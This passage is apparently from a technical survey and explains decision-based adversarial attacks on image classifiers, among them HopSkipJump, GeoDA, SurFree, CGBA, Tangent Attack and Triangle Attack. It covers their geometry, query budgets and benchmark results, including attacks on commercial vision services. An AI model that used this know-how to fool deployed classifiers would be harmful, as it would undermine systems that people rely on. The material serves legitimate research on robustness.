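$$\xi_t = \frac{r_t}{\sqrt{t}}.$$
If the classifier labels $\tilde{x}_t$ correctly, halve $\xi_t$ and try again until the label is wrong.

The next iteration then bisects from $\tilde{x}_t$ back towards the original. In one line, the update is

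$$x_{t+1} = x + (1-\alpha_t)\,(x_t + \xi_t \hat{w}_t - x),$$

where bisection chooses $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 so that $x_{t+1}$ lies on the boundary.

Step 3 usually moves the image further from the original, but also deeper into the mislabelled region. The bisection that follows can then reduce the distance to the original by more than step 3 added.

In a two-pixel example of this effect, the original image is at $(0, 0)$ and a flat boundary lies at distance 0.3, with normal vector $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The attack starts from the mislabelled image $(1, 0)$. Bisection towards the original finds the boundary at $(0.5, 0)$, so $r_1 = 0.5$. The attack then uses the normal estimated from four labels in the previous section, which has direction $(0.51, 0.86)$ and alignment 0.99 with $w$.

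The first step size is $0.5/\sqrt{1} = 0.5$, so the attack moves to $(0.5, 0) + 0.5 \times (0.51, 0.86) \approx (0.76, 0.43)$. This image is 0.87 from the original, which is further than before, but it is still mislabelled, so the step size doesn't need to be halved. Bisection back towards $(0, 0)$ meets the boundary at about $(0.28, 0.16)$. One iteration has reduced the distance from 0.5 to 0.327, and the smallest possible distance is 0.3.

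Real estimates are much worse than this one, but HopSkipJump can still use them. Suppose the estimate has an alignment of 0.5, and its error is perpendicular to both the normal and the current perturbation, as random errors in high-dimensional space nearly are. The same step then reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.44. On a flat boundary with errors of this kind, any estimate with a positive alignment shortens the perturbation if the step is short enough. If the step is too long for the quality of the estimate, the perturbation gets longer. HopSkipJump doesn't check for this, because it halves the step only when the resulting image is classified correctly. The shrinking step size and the growing sample count both reduce this risk in later iterations.

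Nearly all queries go to estimating the normal. On ImageNet, the first iteration uses 100 queries for the estimate, 26 for bisection, and a few to choose the step. In the 25th iteration, the estimate uses 500 queries and bisection still uses 26.

### What the convergence proof covers

Chen and colleagues proved that a version of this update converges, under assumptions that make the problem easier than a hard-label attack. They considered a classifier with two classes and gave the attacker the true normal vector at every step. They also assumed that the score difference $S$ is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and that this gradient never gets close to zero on the boundary. With step size $\xi_t = r_t\,t^{-q}$ for some $q$ between 1/2 and 1, the alignment $c_t$ between the perturbation and the normal at $x_t$ satisfies

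$$0 \le 1 - c_t \le C\,t^{\,q-1}$$

for a constant $C$. The alignment therefore approaches 1.

In the proof, the limits on $q$ come from balancing the gain from a step, which is roughly proportional to $t^{-q}$, against the loss from curvature, which is proportional to its square, $t^{-2q}$. If $q$ is above 1/2, the total loss stays finite however long the attack runs, and if $q$ is below 1, the steps shrink slowly enough for the bound to fall to zero. The practical algorithm uses $1/\sqrt{t}$, or $q = 1/2$, which is just outside the range that the theorem covers.

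An alignment of 1 means that the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, which is true of the shortest perturbation but can also be true of longer ones. In the circle example from the first section, the ray distance from $(0.3, 0)$ is 0.332 to the right and 0.932 to the left, and both rays meet the circle at right angles. An attack that started at the left-hand point with the true normal would stay there, although its perturbation is almost three times as long as necessary. Small errors in the estimated normal would probably move the attack away from this point, because the neighbouring boundary points are closer, but they wouldn't move it away from a local minimum. Chen and his co-authors suspect that targeted attacks on ImageNet may get trapped in bad local minima because they start from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

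The theorem supports the form of the update, but it doesn't show how many queries a real attack needs. ReLU networks also violate its differentiability assumption, because their decision boundaries have creases.

### Searching from the original image

The longer HopSkipJump's step, the less the old perturbation affects the new direction. In the limit of an infinitely long step, the old perturbation has no effect, and the attack searches straight from the original image along the estimated normal. This is what GeoDA does. Rahmati and colleagues estimate the normal $\hat{w}_t$ at the boundary point $x_{t-1}$ and set

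$$x_t = x + g(\hat{w}_t)\,\hat{w}_t,$$

where a line search finds the ray distance $g(\hat{w}_t)$.

GeoDA's update is better when the estimate is good. In the two-pixel example, GeoDA would move from $(0, 0)$ along $(0.51, 0.86)$ and reach the boundary at distance 0.302, compared with HopSkipJump's 0.327. With an estimate of alignment 0.5, however, GeoDA would lengthen the perturbation from 0.5 to 0.6, while HopSkipJump would shorten it to 0.44. On a flat boundary, the length of GeoDA's final perturbation depends only on its last estimate, whereas HopSkipJump's perturbation combines information from all of its estimates. Rahmati and colleagues suggest reusing earlier estimates in GeoDA too, for instance in a weighted average that favours recent ones.

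GeoDA iterates because the decision boundary is curved, so the normal at a distant boundary point differs from the normal at the point nearest the original image. Each iteration moves to a boundary point closer to the image, where the normal is a better approximation of the one at the nearest point. If the boundary were flat, the normal would be the same everywhere, and the attacker could use all its queries on one estimate at any boundary point.

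GeoDA grew out of qFool, an attack presented in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019). qFool adds Gaussian noise until the label changes, bisects to the boundary, estimates the normal from labels, and then, like GeoDA, searches from the original image along that normal. To set the number of queries for each estimate, it adds queries in small batches, checks how much shorter the perturbation has become, and moves to a new boundary point when the improvement per query drops below a threshold.

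For targeted attacks, they considered the region between the original image and a picture of the target class too large for a flat approximation. The targeted version of qFool instead steps slightly off the boundary along the estimated normal and then searches back towards the original image, much as HopSkipJump does. They tested qFool on three ImageNet networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) and on the Google Cloud Vision service. On the networks, qFool's perturbations had a smaller mean squared error than the Boundary Attack's for the same number of queries. However, Mahmood and colleagues note in their survey *Back in Black* that the paper gives no overall success rate.

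### Dividing the queries among iterations

Rahmati and colleagues replaced qFool's trial-and-error allocation with a formula. They first proved that if the estimates are perfect and the radius of curvature of the boundary is larger than the shortest distance $r^*$, the excess distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor $\lambda < 1$ in each iteration:

$$r_{t+1} - r^* \approx \lambda\,(r_t - r^*).$$

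With only $N_t$ labels, each iteration adds an error of at most a constant times $r_t/\sqrt{N_t}$. The iterations that follow shrink this error by $\lambda$ each time, so after $T$ iterations the total error is at most proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lambda^{T-i}\,\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{N_i}} .$$

The best allocation of a fixed budget $N = N_1 + \dots + N_T$ is the one that makes this sum smallest. At the optimum, one extra label must reduce the sum equally in every iteration, or moving a label from one iteration to another would improve it. The reduction from one extra label in iteration $i$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-i} N_i^{-3/2}$ if the distances $r_i$ are nearly equal. Setting these reductions equal gives

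$$N_t \approx \frac{\lambda^{-2t/3}}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lambda^{-2i/3}}\,N, \qquad \frac{N_{t+1}}{N_t} \approx \lambda^{-2/3}.$$

Early estimates can be rough because later iterations correct most of their error. The last estimate gets the most queries because no later iteration can correct it.

In their experiments, Rahmati and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.6$, which gives each iteration about 41% more queries than the one before. They chose the number of iterations so that the first iteration would get about 70 queries. A budget of 1,000 queries then allows six iterations, with roughly 60, 85, 119, 168, 236 and 332 queries. A budget of 20,000 allows only 14 iterations because the allocations grow quickly.

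The theory only weakly supports the rule on large images. The constant in the error bound is about $\sqrt{d}$, and with 332 labels on ImageNet, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is about 21, so the bound allows an error many times as long as the perturbation. The constant cancels when the bound is minimised, so it doesn't affect the ratio between iterations, but even the minimised bound is too loose to estimate the actual error well.

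Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Rahmati and colleagues tried different values of $\lambda$ on ten images outside their test set. GeoDA did worst near the two extremes, a single iteration with all the queries ($\lambda$ near 0) and equal shares for all iterations ($\lambda = 1$). When they compared both extremes directly with $\lambda = 0.6$, the single iteration did worst. If the boundary were flat, a single iteration with one large estimate would have done best, so curvature is large enough to matter at the distances where GeoDA starts.

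### Changing the direction for other norms

The same estimated normal can serve other norms, because the shortest route to a flat boundary depends on how one measures length. The general solution appeared in Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. The $L_p$ norm of a perturbation is $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which gives L2 at $p = 2$ and approaches L-infinity as $p$ grows. With $q = p/(p-1)$, the smallest perturbation in this norm that reaches a flat boundary at Euclidean distance $r^*$ has entries

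$$\delta_i = r^*\,\frac{|w_i|^{\,q-1}\,\text{sign}(w_i)}{\sum_j |w_j|^{\,q}} .$$

For L2, $q = 2$ and the formula reduces to $r^* w$, a step along the normal. For L-infinity, $q = 1$ and the size of each $w_i$ drops out of the numerator:

$$\delta = \frac{r^*}{\sum_j |w_j|}\,\text{sign}(w).$$

Every pixel value moves by the same amount, for the same reason as in FGSM.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 solution is $(0.18, 0.24)$, with L-infinity norm 0.24. The sign solution is $(0.214, 0.214)$, which has a smaller L-infinity norm and an L2 norm of 0.303, slightly above the minimum of 0.3.

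GeoDA uses the estimated normal as its direction for L2 and $\text{sign}(\hat{w}_t)$ for L-infinity. The paper's general formula omits the factor $|w_i|^{q-1}$ and would give a sign vector for every norm, but its separate L2 and L-infinity updates are correct. The L-infinity version uses the same kind of query but needs the signs to be right. If the entries of the normal are roughly Gaussian, an estimate from 1,000 labels on ImageNet, with alignment 0.065, gets only about 52% of the signs right.

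HopSkipJump also has an L-infinity version, which steps along the sign of the estimated normal. To move back toward the original image, it limits the change to each pixel instead of shrinking all the changes in proportion. It uses bisection to find the smallest limit that still gives a wrong label.

For the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, the best strategy is to change only the pixel values with the largest entries in the normal. Each value can move only as far as 0 or 1, so changing one is rarely enough. GeoDA pushes the $k$ most influential values to 0 or 1, using the smallest $k$ that crosses its flat estimate of the boundary. It chooses $k$ without querying the classifier, so the resulting image may not change the classifier's label. With 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, GeoDA changed the label for 91% of images while altering a median of 2.4% of the pixel values. SparseFool, a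 white-box attack, succeeded on every image and altered 0.23%.

### Measured distances

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on several datasets in 2019. In untargeted attacks on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, using 1,000 test images, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 0.56 with 1,000 queries, about a fifth of the Boundary Attack's 2.78. With 20,000 queries, it was 0.13, about half the Boundary Attack's 0.27. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving when it reached the limit of 25,000 queries.

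In 2020, Rahmati and colleagues compared GeoDA with all three earlier attacks, using ResNet-50 and 350 ImageNet images. The table gives the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks, and the number of iterations each attack completed with 20,000 queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 800 |
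| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | 3 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 42 |
| GeoDA, whole space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 14 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 14 |

In this comparison, GeoDA without a subspace found perturbations 19% shorter than HopSkipJump's with 1,000 queries and 43% shorter with 20,000. GeoDA's L-infinity perturbations were also smaller. With 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.012 for HopSkipJump, 0.009 for GeoDA without a subspace and 0.003 for GeoDA with low frequencies. The last figure is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image file.

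GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJump is less certain than the table suggests. In Chen and colleagues' own test on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's medians (9.75, 2.30 and 0.84) are lower than those of whole-space GeoDA at every budget, and lower than those of low-frequency GeoDA at 5,000 and 20,000 queries. The two papers used different images, and perhaps different starting points, so their results aren't directly comparable. But their HopSkipJump results differ by more than GeoDA's lead in the table.

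An appendix to the GeoDA paper repeats the medians 11.76, 3.35 and 1.06 for ResNet-50 but lists different query budgets (500, 2,000 and 10,000), with no explanation. If the appendix is right, GeoDA is considerably more efficient than the main comparison shows.

### Plateaus between updates

HopSkipJump and GeoDA shorten the perturbation only when they finish an estimate and move to a new boundary point. While they collect labels for an estimate, the best adversarial image stays the same, so a plot of distance against queries shows a plateau. With a budget of 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's last estimates take about 650 queries each. GeoDA's plateaus are longer. With a budget of 5,000, the last of its ten estimates takes about 1,500 queries.

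In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer criticised these plateaus as a waste of queries and proposed an attack that doesn't estimate the normal. They argued that earlier papers hid the plateaus by plotting distance against the number of iterations. This isn't quite fair, since the main distance plots for both HopSkipJump and GeoDA have queries on the horizontal axis. However, a curve that joins one point per iteration can still make the progress look smoother than it was.

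Maho and colleagues looked for the plateaus by running the attacks on ResNet-18 with 350 ImageNet images. They started every attack from the same mislabelled images and recorded the smallest distance found so far after each query. The plateaus were still visible in the average over all images, because each attack updates after the same number of queries on every image. When they ran HopSkipJump with $10\sqrt{t}$ labels per estimate instead of $100\sqrt{t}$, the plateaus became shorter. They concluded that the smaller samples didn't slow convergence, because each update achieved less but updates came more often.

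Plateaus matter most when the budget is small. With 1,000 queries, SurFree brought 57% of images within an L2 distance of 10, compared with 52% for GeoDA and 23% for HopSkipJump. An attack that runs out of queries during an estimate never uses the labels it has collected since the last update. GeoDA can avoid this by fitting its schedule to a budget known in advance.

Batching can also shorten the time a plateau takes, though not the number of queries. The queries within one estimate don't depend on each other, so an attacker who can submit images in batches can run them in parallel. In the Boundary Attack, each move depends on the previous label, so the queries must run one after another.

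With larger budgets, the labels collected during plateaus can help. QEBA, which is HopSkipJump with sampling in a subspace, overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries. At 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump with the smaller samples and 4.63 for GeoDA. GeoDA may have come last because its perturbation, under the flat model, is only as good as its latest estimate, or because its subspace had 5,625 dimensions, while QEBA's had a quarter of all dimensions.

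## How do searches along tangents, triangles and semicircles shorten the perturbation?

An attacker who has found one boundary point can look for another closer to the original image by searching a plane (a two-dimensional slice of image space) that contains both the image and the known point. Four attacks from 2021 to 2023 do this. SurFree and Triangle Attack choose the plane at random, while Tangent Attack and CGBA choose it using an estimated normal vector to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in any such plane lies on a semicircle that the attacker can draw without knowing where the rest of the boundary is.

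### Why the nearest point lies on a semicircle

Let $x$ be the original image and $x_b$ a boundary point at distance $r$ from it. If the boundary is flat, it cuts the plane in a straight line through $x_b$. The point on this line nearest to $x$ is the foot of the perpendicular from $x$, so the lines from that point to $x$ and $x_b$ meet at a right angle. By the converse of Thales' theorem, this point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from $x$ to $x_b$.

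To describe the circle, let $u$ be the direction from $x$ to $x_b$ and $v$ a direction in the plane perpendicular to $u$, both of length 1. The points of the circle are

$$z(\theta) = x + r\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v), \qquad -90^\circ \le \theta \le 90^\circ .$$

The distance from $x$ to $z(\theta)$ is $r\cos\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the point is $x_b$, and at $\pm 90^\circ$ it is $x$ itself.

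Let $\psi$ be the angle between $u$ and the direction from $x$ to the nearest point of the line. That point is $z(\psi)$, at distance $r\cos\psi$. The distance by which $z(\theta)$ lies beyond the boundary, on the mislabelled side, is

$$\frac{r}{2}\left[\cos(2\theta-\psi)-\cos\psi\right],$$

which is positive exactly when $\theta$ is between 0 and $\psi$. The label therefore changes only once along the semicircle that leads from $x_b$ through the nearest point to $x$, and bisection along the arc finds the change. Every mislabelled image it meets on the way is also closer to the original than $x_b$ was.

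In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the original image is at $(0,0)$, the flat boundary is at distance 0.3 with normal $(0.6, 0.8)$, and one boundary point is at $(0.5, 0)$. The circle has centre $(0.25, 0)$ and radius 0.25. The nearest boundary point, $(0.18, 0.24)$, lies on this circle at $\psi = 53.1^\circ$. Bisection starts with the range from $0^\circ$ to $90^\circ$. A query at $45^\circ$ returns a wrong label at distance 0.354. Queries at $67.5^\circ$ and $56.25^\circ$ return the correct label, and one at $50.6^\circ$ returns a wrong label at distance 0.317. These four queries shorten the perturbation from 0.5 to 0.317 without estimating the normal.

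A two-pixel image has only one plane, so the search there can find the true minimum. In a larger image, each plane contains only part of the normal vector $w$. Let $c = w\cdot u$ be the alignment of the current perturbation and $t = w\cdot v$ the alignment of the new direction. The part of $w$ inside the plane is $c\,u + t\,v$, and the nearest point in the plane lies in that direction. Its alignment with $w$ is the length of that part, so

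$$c_{\text{new}}^2 = c^2 + t^2, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r^*}{\sqrt{c^2+t^2}},$$

where $r^*$ is again the shortest distance to the boundary.

Suppose an image has three pixels, with $w = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$ and $r^* = 0.3$. A perturbation of the first pixel alone has alignment 0.6 and length 0.5. Searching the plane that adds the second pixel raises the squared alignment to $0.36 + 0.2304 = 0.5904$ and cuts the length to 0.39. Adding the third pixel raises the squared alignment to 1 and cuts the length to 0.3, the minimum. Since the squared entries of $w$ add to 1, an attacker who searched enough perpendicular directions to span the whole space would always reach the minimum on a flat boundary. On ImageNet that would take about 150,000 directions, so a practical attack has to find directions with a large $t$ or search each one with few queries.

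### SurFree searches random planes

SurFree, from Maho and colleagues, chooses $v$ at random. Each round has three steps.

1. Draw a random direction and remove its components along the current perturbation and along up to 100 of the most recent directions. On a flat boundary, a direction that the attack has already searched has nothing more to contribute.
2. Query the circle at up to six angles, initially $30^\circ$, $-30^\circ$, $20^\circ$, $-20^\circ$, $10^\circ$ and $-10^\circ$, and stop at the first wrong label. The attack tries both signs because it doesn't know on which side of $u$ the nearest point lies.
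3. If all six labels are correct, abandon the direction and reduce the largest angle by 2% for the next one. If one is wrong, bisect between that angle and the next larger one with at most ten queries, and increase the largest angle by about 2%.

An abandoned direction takes six queries and a successful one at most 16. To test whether the bisection is worth its queries, Maho and colleagues ran a version without it on MNIST, which performed as well as the full version only at the beginning of the attack.

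SurFree's performance depends heavily on how it generates its random directions. It builds them from cosine waves within blocks of $8 \times 8$ pixels, as JPEG compression does, and uses only the lower half of the frequencies. It makes a wave stronger where the original picture already contains it, which also makes the change harder to see. On ImageNet pictures, with 1,000 queries, the mean L2 distance was 17.20 with plain pixel noise and 10.22 with these directions. When SurFree instead used waves that stretched across the whole image, as its competitors did, its lead over them lasted only until about 800 queries, compared with about 3,750 before. Much of its lead therefore comes from its choice of directions rather than from the semicircular search.

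### CGBA searches the plane of the estimated normal

*CGBA* (Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack; Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) kept the semicircle but replaced the random direction with an estimate of the normal. Its $i$-th iteration runs as follows.

1. Query $30\sqrt{i}$ random perturbations around the boundary point $x_b$ and combine their labels into an estimated normal $\hat w$, as GeoDA does. On ImageNet the perturbations come from low frequencies, a sixteenth of all dimensions.
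2. In the plane that contains the current perturbation and $\hat w$, query the semicircle on the side of $\hat w$ at $45^\circ$, $67.5^\circ$, $78.75^\circ$ and so on, until a label is correct.
3. Bisect along the arc between $x_b$ and that point, until the two ends are at most 0.0001 apart.

At a distance of 10 from the original image, the third step takes about 17 queries if the query at $45^\circ$ returned the correct label. So the search takes almost 20 queries in the first iteration and about as many in the 25th, while the estimate grows from 30 queries to 150.

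No point on the circle is further than $r$ from the original image, so a poor estimate can't lengthen the perturbation. GeoDA lacks this safeguard because it searches straight along the estimated normal. That direction also lies in CGBA's plane, so on a flat boundary the semicircle search always does at least as well. Reza and colleagues compared the two searches on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, giving both the same boundary points and estimated normals. The semicircle search found clearly shorter perturbations at every number of labels they tried.

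CGBA's search along the semicircle also determines how far the perturbation turns toward the estimated normal. HopSkipJump adds the estimated normal to the old perturbation in a proportion set by a formula, while CGBA finds the best proportion by querying the classifier.

### Tangent Attack touches a hemisphere

Tangent Attack (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021, *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*) changes only the jump that HopSkipJump makes after each estimate of the boundary's normal. It places an imaginary hemisphere of radius $R$ on the boundary, centred at $x_b$, with its dome on the mislabelled side. Many lines from the original image are tangent to the dome. The attack takes the one in the plane of the current perturbation and the estimated normal, jumps to the tangent point $k$, and then bisects from $k$ straight back towards the original image.

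The point $k$ also lies on the semicircle, because the lines from $k$ to $x$ and $x_b$ meet at a right angle, as a tangent and radius do at the point of contact. The radius $R$ determines the position of $k$ on the semicircle through $\sin\theta = R/r$. Tangent Attack therefore tests one or a few points on the semicircle, while CGBA bisects along the whole arc.

In iteration $i$, the radius $R$ starts at $r/\sqrt{i}$. If the classifier labels the tangent point $k$ correctly, the attack halves the radius and tries again. This always happens in the first iteration, because $R = r$ makes the tangent point the original image. In the two-pixel example, halving gives $R = 0.25$ and $\theta = 30^\circ$. The classifier mislabels the new point $k = (0.375, 0.217)$, and bisection back towards the original meets the boundary at distance 0.326. A radius of 0.4 would have placed $k$ at the nearest boundary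 point, at distance 0.3.

Ma and colleagues proved that $k$ is the best point of the hemisphere to jump to, in the sense that the line from $k$ to the original image meets the boundary as close to the original as possible. The theorem assumes that

- the boundary is flat,
- the attacker knows its normal, and
- $R$ is no larger than the distance from $x_b$ to the nearest boundary point, which is 0.4 in the example.

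The proof first reduces the problem to the plane. The hemisphere is convex and symmetric about the plane, so projecting one of its points onto the plane keeps that point in the hemisphere. The projection also never moves the resulting boundary point further from $x$. Within the plane, a line from $x$ at angle $\theta$ to the current perturbation meets the boundary at distance $r^*/\cos(\psi-\theta)$. This distance falls as $\theta$ grows towards $\psi$, and the tangent has the largest $\theta$ of all lines that reach the hemisphere. The condition on the radius ensures that the tangent's angle doesn't exceed $\psi$. On a flat boundary, the halving rule enforces this condition, since $k$ has a wrong label only if $\theta$ is at most $\psi$.

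The theorem covers a single jump with a given radius. It doesn't show that $r/\sqrt{i}$ is a good radius, and a real attacker has only a rough estimate of the normal. Tangent Attack's advantage over a HopSkipJump jump of the same length can also be small. If the estimated normal is nearly perpendicular to the current perturbation, as it is early in an attack on a large image, HopSkipJump turns by $\arctan(R/r)$ and Tangent Attack by $\arcsin(R/r)$. With $R = r/\sqrt{i}$, these angles are $26.6^\circ$ and $30^\circ$ in the fourth iteration, and $11.3^\circ$ and $11.5^\circ$ in the 25th.

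### Triangle Attack adjusts an angle

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, go back to random planes and also stop returning to the boundary after each step. The original image, the current mislabelled image and the next candidate form a triangle. Let $\beta$ be its angle at the original image and $\alpha$ its angle at the candidate. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance from the original is

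$$r_{\text{new}} = r\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha}.$$

In any triangle the shorter side is opposite the smaller angle. The perturbation therefore shrinks if the angle at the current image, $180^\circ - \alpha - \beta$, is smaller than $\alpha$, which means $\beta + 2\alpha > 180^\circ$.

With $\alpha = 90^\circ$, the formula becomes $r\cos\beta$ and the candidate lies on the semicircle. Triangle Attack starts at this value and keeps $\alpha$ within 0.1 radians ($5.7^\circ$) of it. A larger $\alpha$ puts the candidate slightly inside the semicircle, and a smaller one puts it slightly outside. For $r = 0.5$ and $\beta = 45^\circ$, the candidate's distance is 0.354 at $\alpha = 90^\circ$, 0.318 at the largest permitted $\alpha$ and 0.389 at the smallest.

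Each round goes through these steps:

1. Draw a random line through the original image from the lowest 10% of frequencies. The line and the current image define a plane.
2. Query the candidate with $\beta$ at its lower limit, about $11.25^\circ$, and if its label is correct, query its mirror image on the other side of the current perturbation. If both labels are correct, give up the plane.
3. Otherwise increase $\beta$ by two rounds of bisection, each with one or two queries, and move to the best candidate.
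4. After every query, raise $\alpha$ by 0.01 radians if the label was wrong, or lower it by 0.0005 if it was correct.

Searching a plane takes two queries if it fails and about three to six if it succeeds. The steps in the angle $\alpha$ are unequal because most queries fail. With these steps, $\alpha$ still rises on average as long as more than about one query in 21 returns a wrong label.

The adjustment assumes that a smaller $\alpha$ makes a wrong label more likely. This is true on a flat boundary, because a smaller $\alpha$ moves the candidate outwards along the same ray, and everything beyond the boundary has a wrong label. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, draw curved boundaries where it is false. In one, the mislabelled region ends a little further out, so lowering $\alpha$ moves the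 candidate away from it, and the attack uses up its queries even though a larger $\alpha$ would have succeeded. The drawings don't show how often this happens with real classifiers. Triangle Attack also changes planes after two failures, which should make it rare for the whole attack to fail this way. Meng and colleagues replaced the rule with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that records which adjustments have worked, and they report similar or better success with half the queries.

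Wang and colleagues tested Triangle Attack's decision not to return to the boundary by adding a bisection after each successful triangle. The success rate within 1,000 queries fell as they gave the bisection more queries. The choice of subspace mattered far more. On ResNet-18, with a distance limit of about 3.9 in L2, Triangle Attack succeeded on 3.0% of images when it worked with pixels, 25.5% with all frequencies and 51.5% with low frequencies only. A properly scaled cosine transform preserves lengths and angles, so a triangle has the same shape in either space, and the improvement must come from the lines the attack samples.

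### How much does each query achieve on a flat boundary?

Reza and colleagues say CGBA's results refute Maho and colleagues' claim that skipping normal estimation saves queries. The rule $c_{\text{new}}^2 = c^2 + t^2$ can be used to compare the two approaches in the flat model. The following calculation is not in any of the papers.

For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $t^2$ averages about $1/d$, so searching $k$ random directions perfectly gives a squared alignment of about $k/d$. An estimate from $N$ labels has a squared alignment of about $(2/\pi)N/d$, or $0.64\,N/d$, as long as $N$ is much smaller than $d$. Searching the plane of the estimate adds roughly this amount to $c^2$. Later estimates add to $c^2$ in the same way, so ten small estimates add as much as one large estimate with the same total number of labels.

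SurFree and attacks that estimate the boundary's normal both add up random vectors, but they use different numbers of queries per vector. An estimate uses one, which gives only the sign of the vector's alignment with the normal. That one label yields 64% of the squared alignment that a perfect search along the vector would. SurFree uses up to 15 more queries per vector to get the remaining 36%, although it could use them to try new vectors instead.

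The table applies this to 1,000 queries on ImageNet in the whole image space. The calculation uses roughly ten queries per direction for SurFree, roughly four per direction for Triangle Attack, and 18 per search along the arc for CGBA.

| Approach | What 1,000 queries buy | Alignment | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 queries per direction | 100 directions | 0.026 | $39\,r^*$ |
| Random, 4 queries per direction | 250 directions | 0.041 | $25\,r^*$ |
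| CGBA's schedule | 11 estimates from 774 labels | 0.057 | $17\,r^*$ |

Searching along random directions would match CGBA only if each direction took about two queries, which is barely enough to find out which side of the current perturbation to search. Drawing the vectors from a better subspace improves all three rows by the same factor, as long as the number of labels stays well below the number of dimensions.

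Random planes shorten the perturbation most at the start, when it is little better than a random direction. The first plane typically turns it by about $45^\circ$ and shortens it by 29%. After 100 planes, the next one typically turns it by only about $6^\circ$ and shortens it by 0.5%. SurFree can still make such small turns because it keeps reducing the angles it tests, but Triangle Attack never tests a $\beta$ below $11.25^\circ$. With $\alpha$ at $90^\circ$, the first test in a plane succeeds only if $t$ is at least a fifth of $c$, and even with the smallest $\alpha$, $t$ must be at least a tenth of $c$. Such planes become rare as $c$ grows, so Triangle Attack should start fast and then stall.

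The flat model also predicts that HopSkipJump would gain little from searching along a semicircle. When the attack starts from a random direction, its fixed formula for mixing old and new directions gives a perturbation only about 8% longer after six iterations than the best mix would.

### Comparisons with earlier attacks

The published comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and use classifiers of that period. In several of them the ranking depends on the budget.

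SurFree's advantage is greatest with few queries. On ResNet-18 with 500 queries, it found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 10 for 44% of images, compared with 32% for QEBA, 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJump. With 2,000 queries, the figures were 73%, 69%, 70% and 40%, in the same order. Maho and colleagues report means and success rates but no medians.

Ma and colleagues also report means, from 1,000 ImageNet pictures per network. Tangent Attack with a hemisphere helped most in targeted attacks:

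| Network and attack type | Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, targeted | HopSkipJump | 95.3 | 52.5 | 30.4 |
| | Tangent Attack | 80.3 | 42.1 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-101, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 27.4 | 7.65 | 4.02 |
| | Tangent Attack | 26.8 | 7.73 | 4.11 |

In the untargeted attack on ResNet-101, HopSkipJump had overtaken the tangent attack by the time both had used 5,000 queries. The turning angles become almost equal after a few iterations, so one would expect a negligible difference. They don't explain the lasting gain in targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues also built the tangent jump into QEBA. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, this raised the mean distance from 100.3 to 104.5 at 300 queries but lowered it from 79.6 to 75.6 at 1,000.

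Wang and colleagues ran Triangle Attack on 200 ImageNet pictures. With 1,000 queries on ResNet-18 and the L2 limit of about 3.9, it succeeded on 51.5% of them, so its median distance was just under the limit. SurFree succeeded on 36.0% and GeoDA on 30.5%. They also attacked Tencent's commercial image-recognition service with 20 pictures at the same limit. With 200 queries, Triangle Attack succeeded on 8, compared with 5 for SurFree and 3 for GeoDA. With 1,000 queries it succeeded on 13, only one more than GeoDA and three more than SurFree.

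Triangle Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 did not exceed 60% at this limit, even with 10,000 queries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the attack as a warm-up. When they switched to QEBA's normal estimates after 2,000 queries, the combined attack reached 95% with 7,000 queries, while the best earlier attack reached 92% with 9,000.

Only Reza and colleagues compare all four methods and report medians, but they used the other version of Tangent Attack, also proposed by Ma and colleagues in 2021, which replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid. They used 1,000 ImageNet images for each network. ViT is an image classifier built as a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

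| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 | ResNet-50, 20,000 | ViT, 1,000 | ViT, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 26.41 | 2.74 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | 15.39 | 3.38 |
| Tangent Attack (ellipsoid) | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 28.14 | 2.82 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | 14.96 | 1.61 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | 8.86 | 5.65 |
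| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 10.62 | 0.78 |

Triangle Attack ranks first on ViT and a close second on ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries, but last on both with 20,000. On ResNet-50, the extra 19,000 queries shortened Triangle Attack's median perturbation by 24% and SurFree's by 89%, which fits the stall the flat model predicts.

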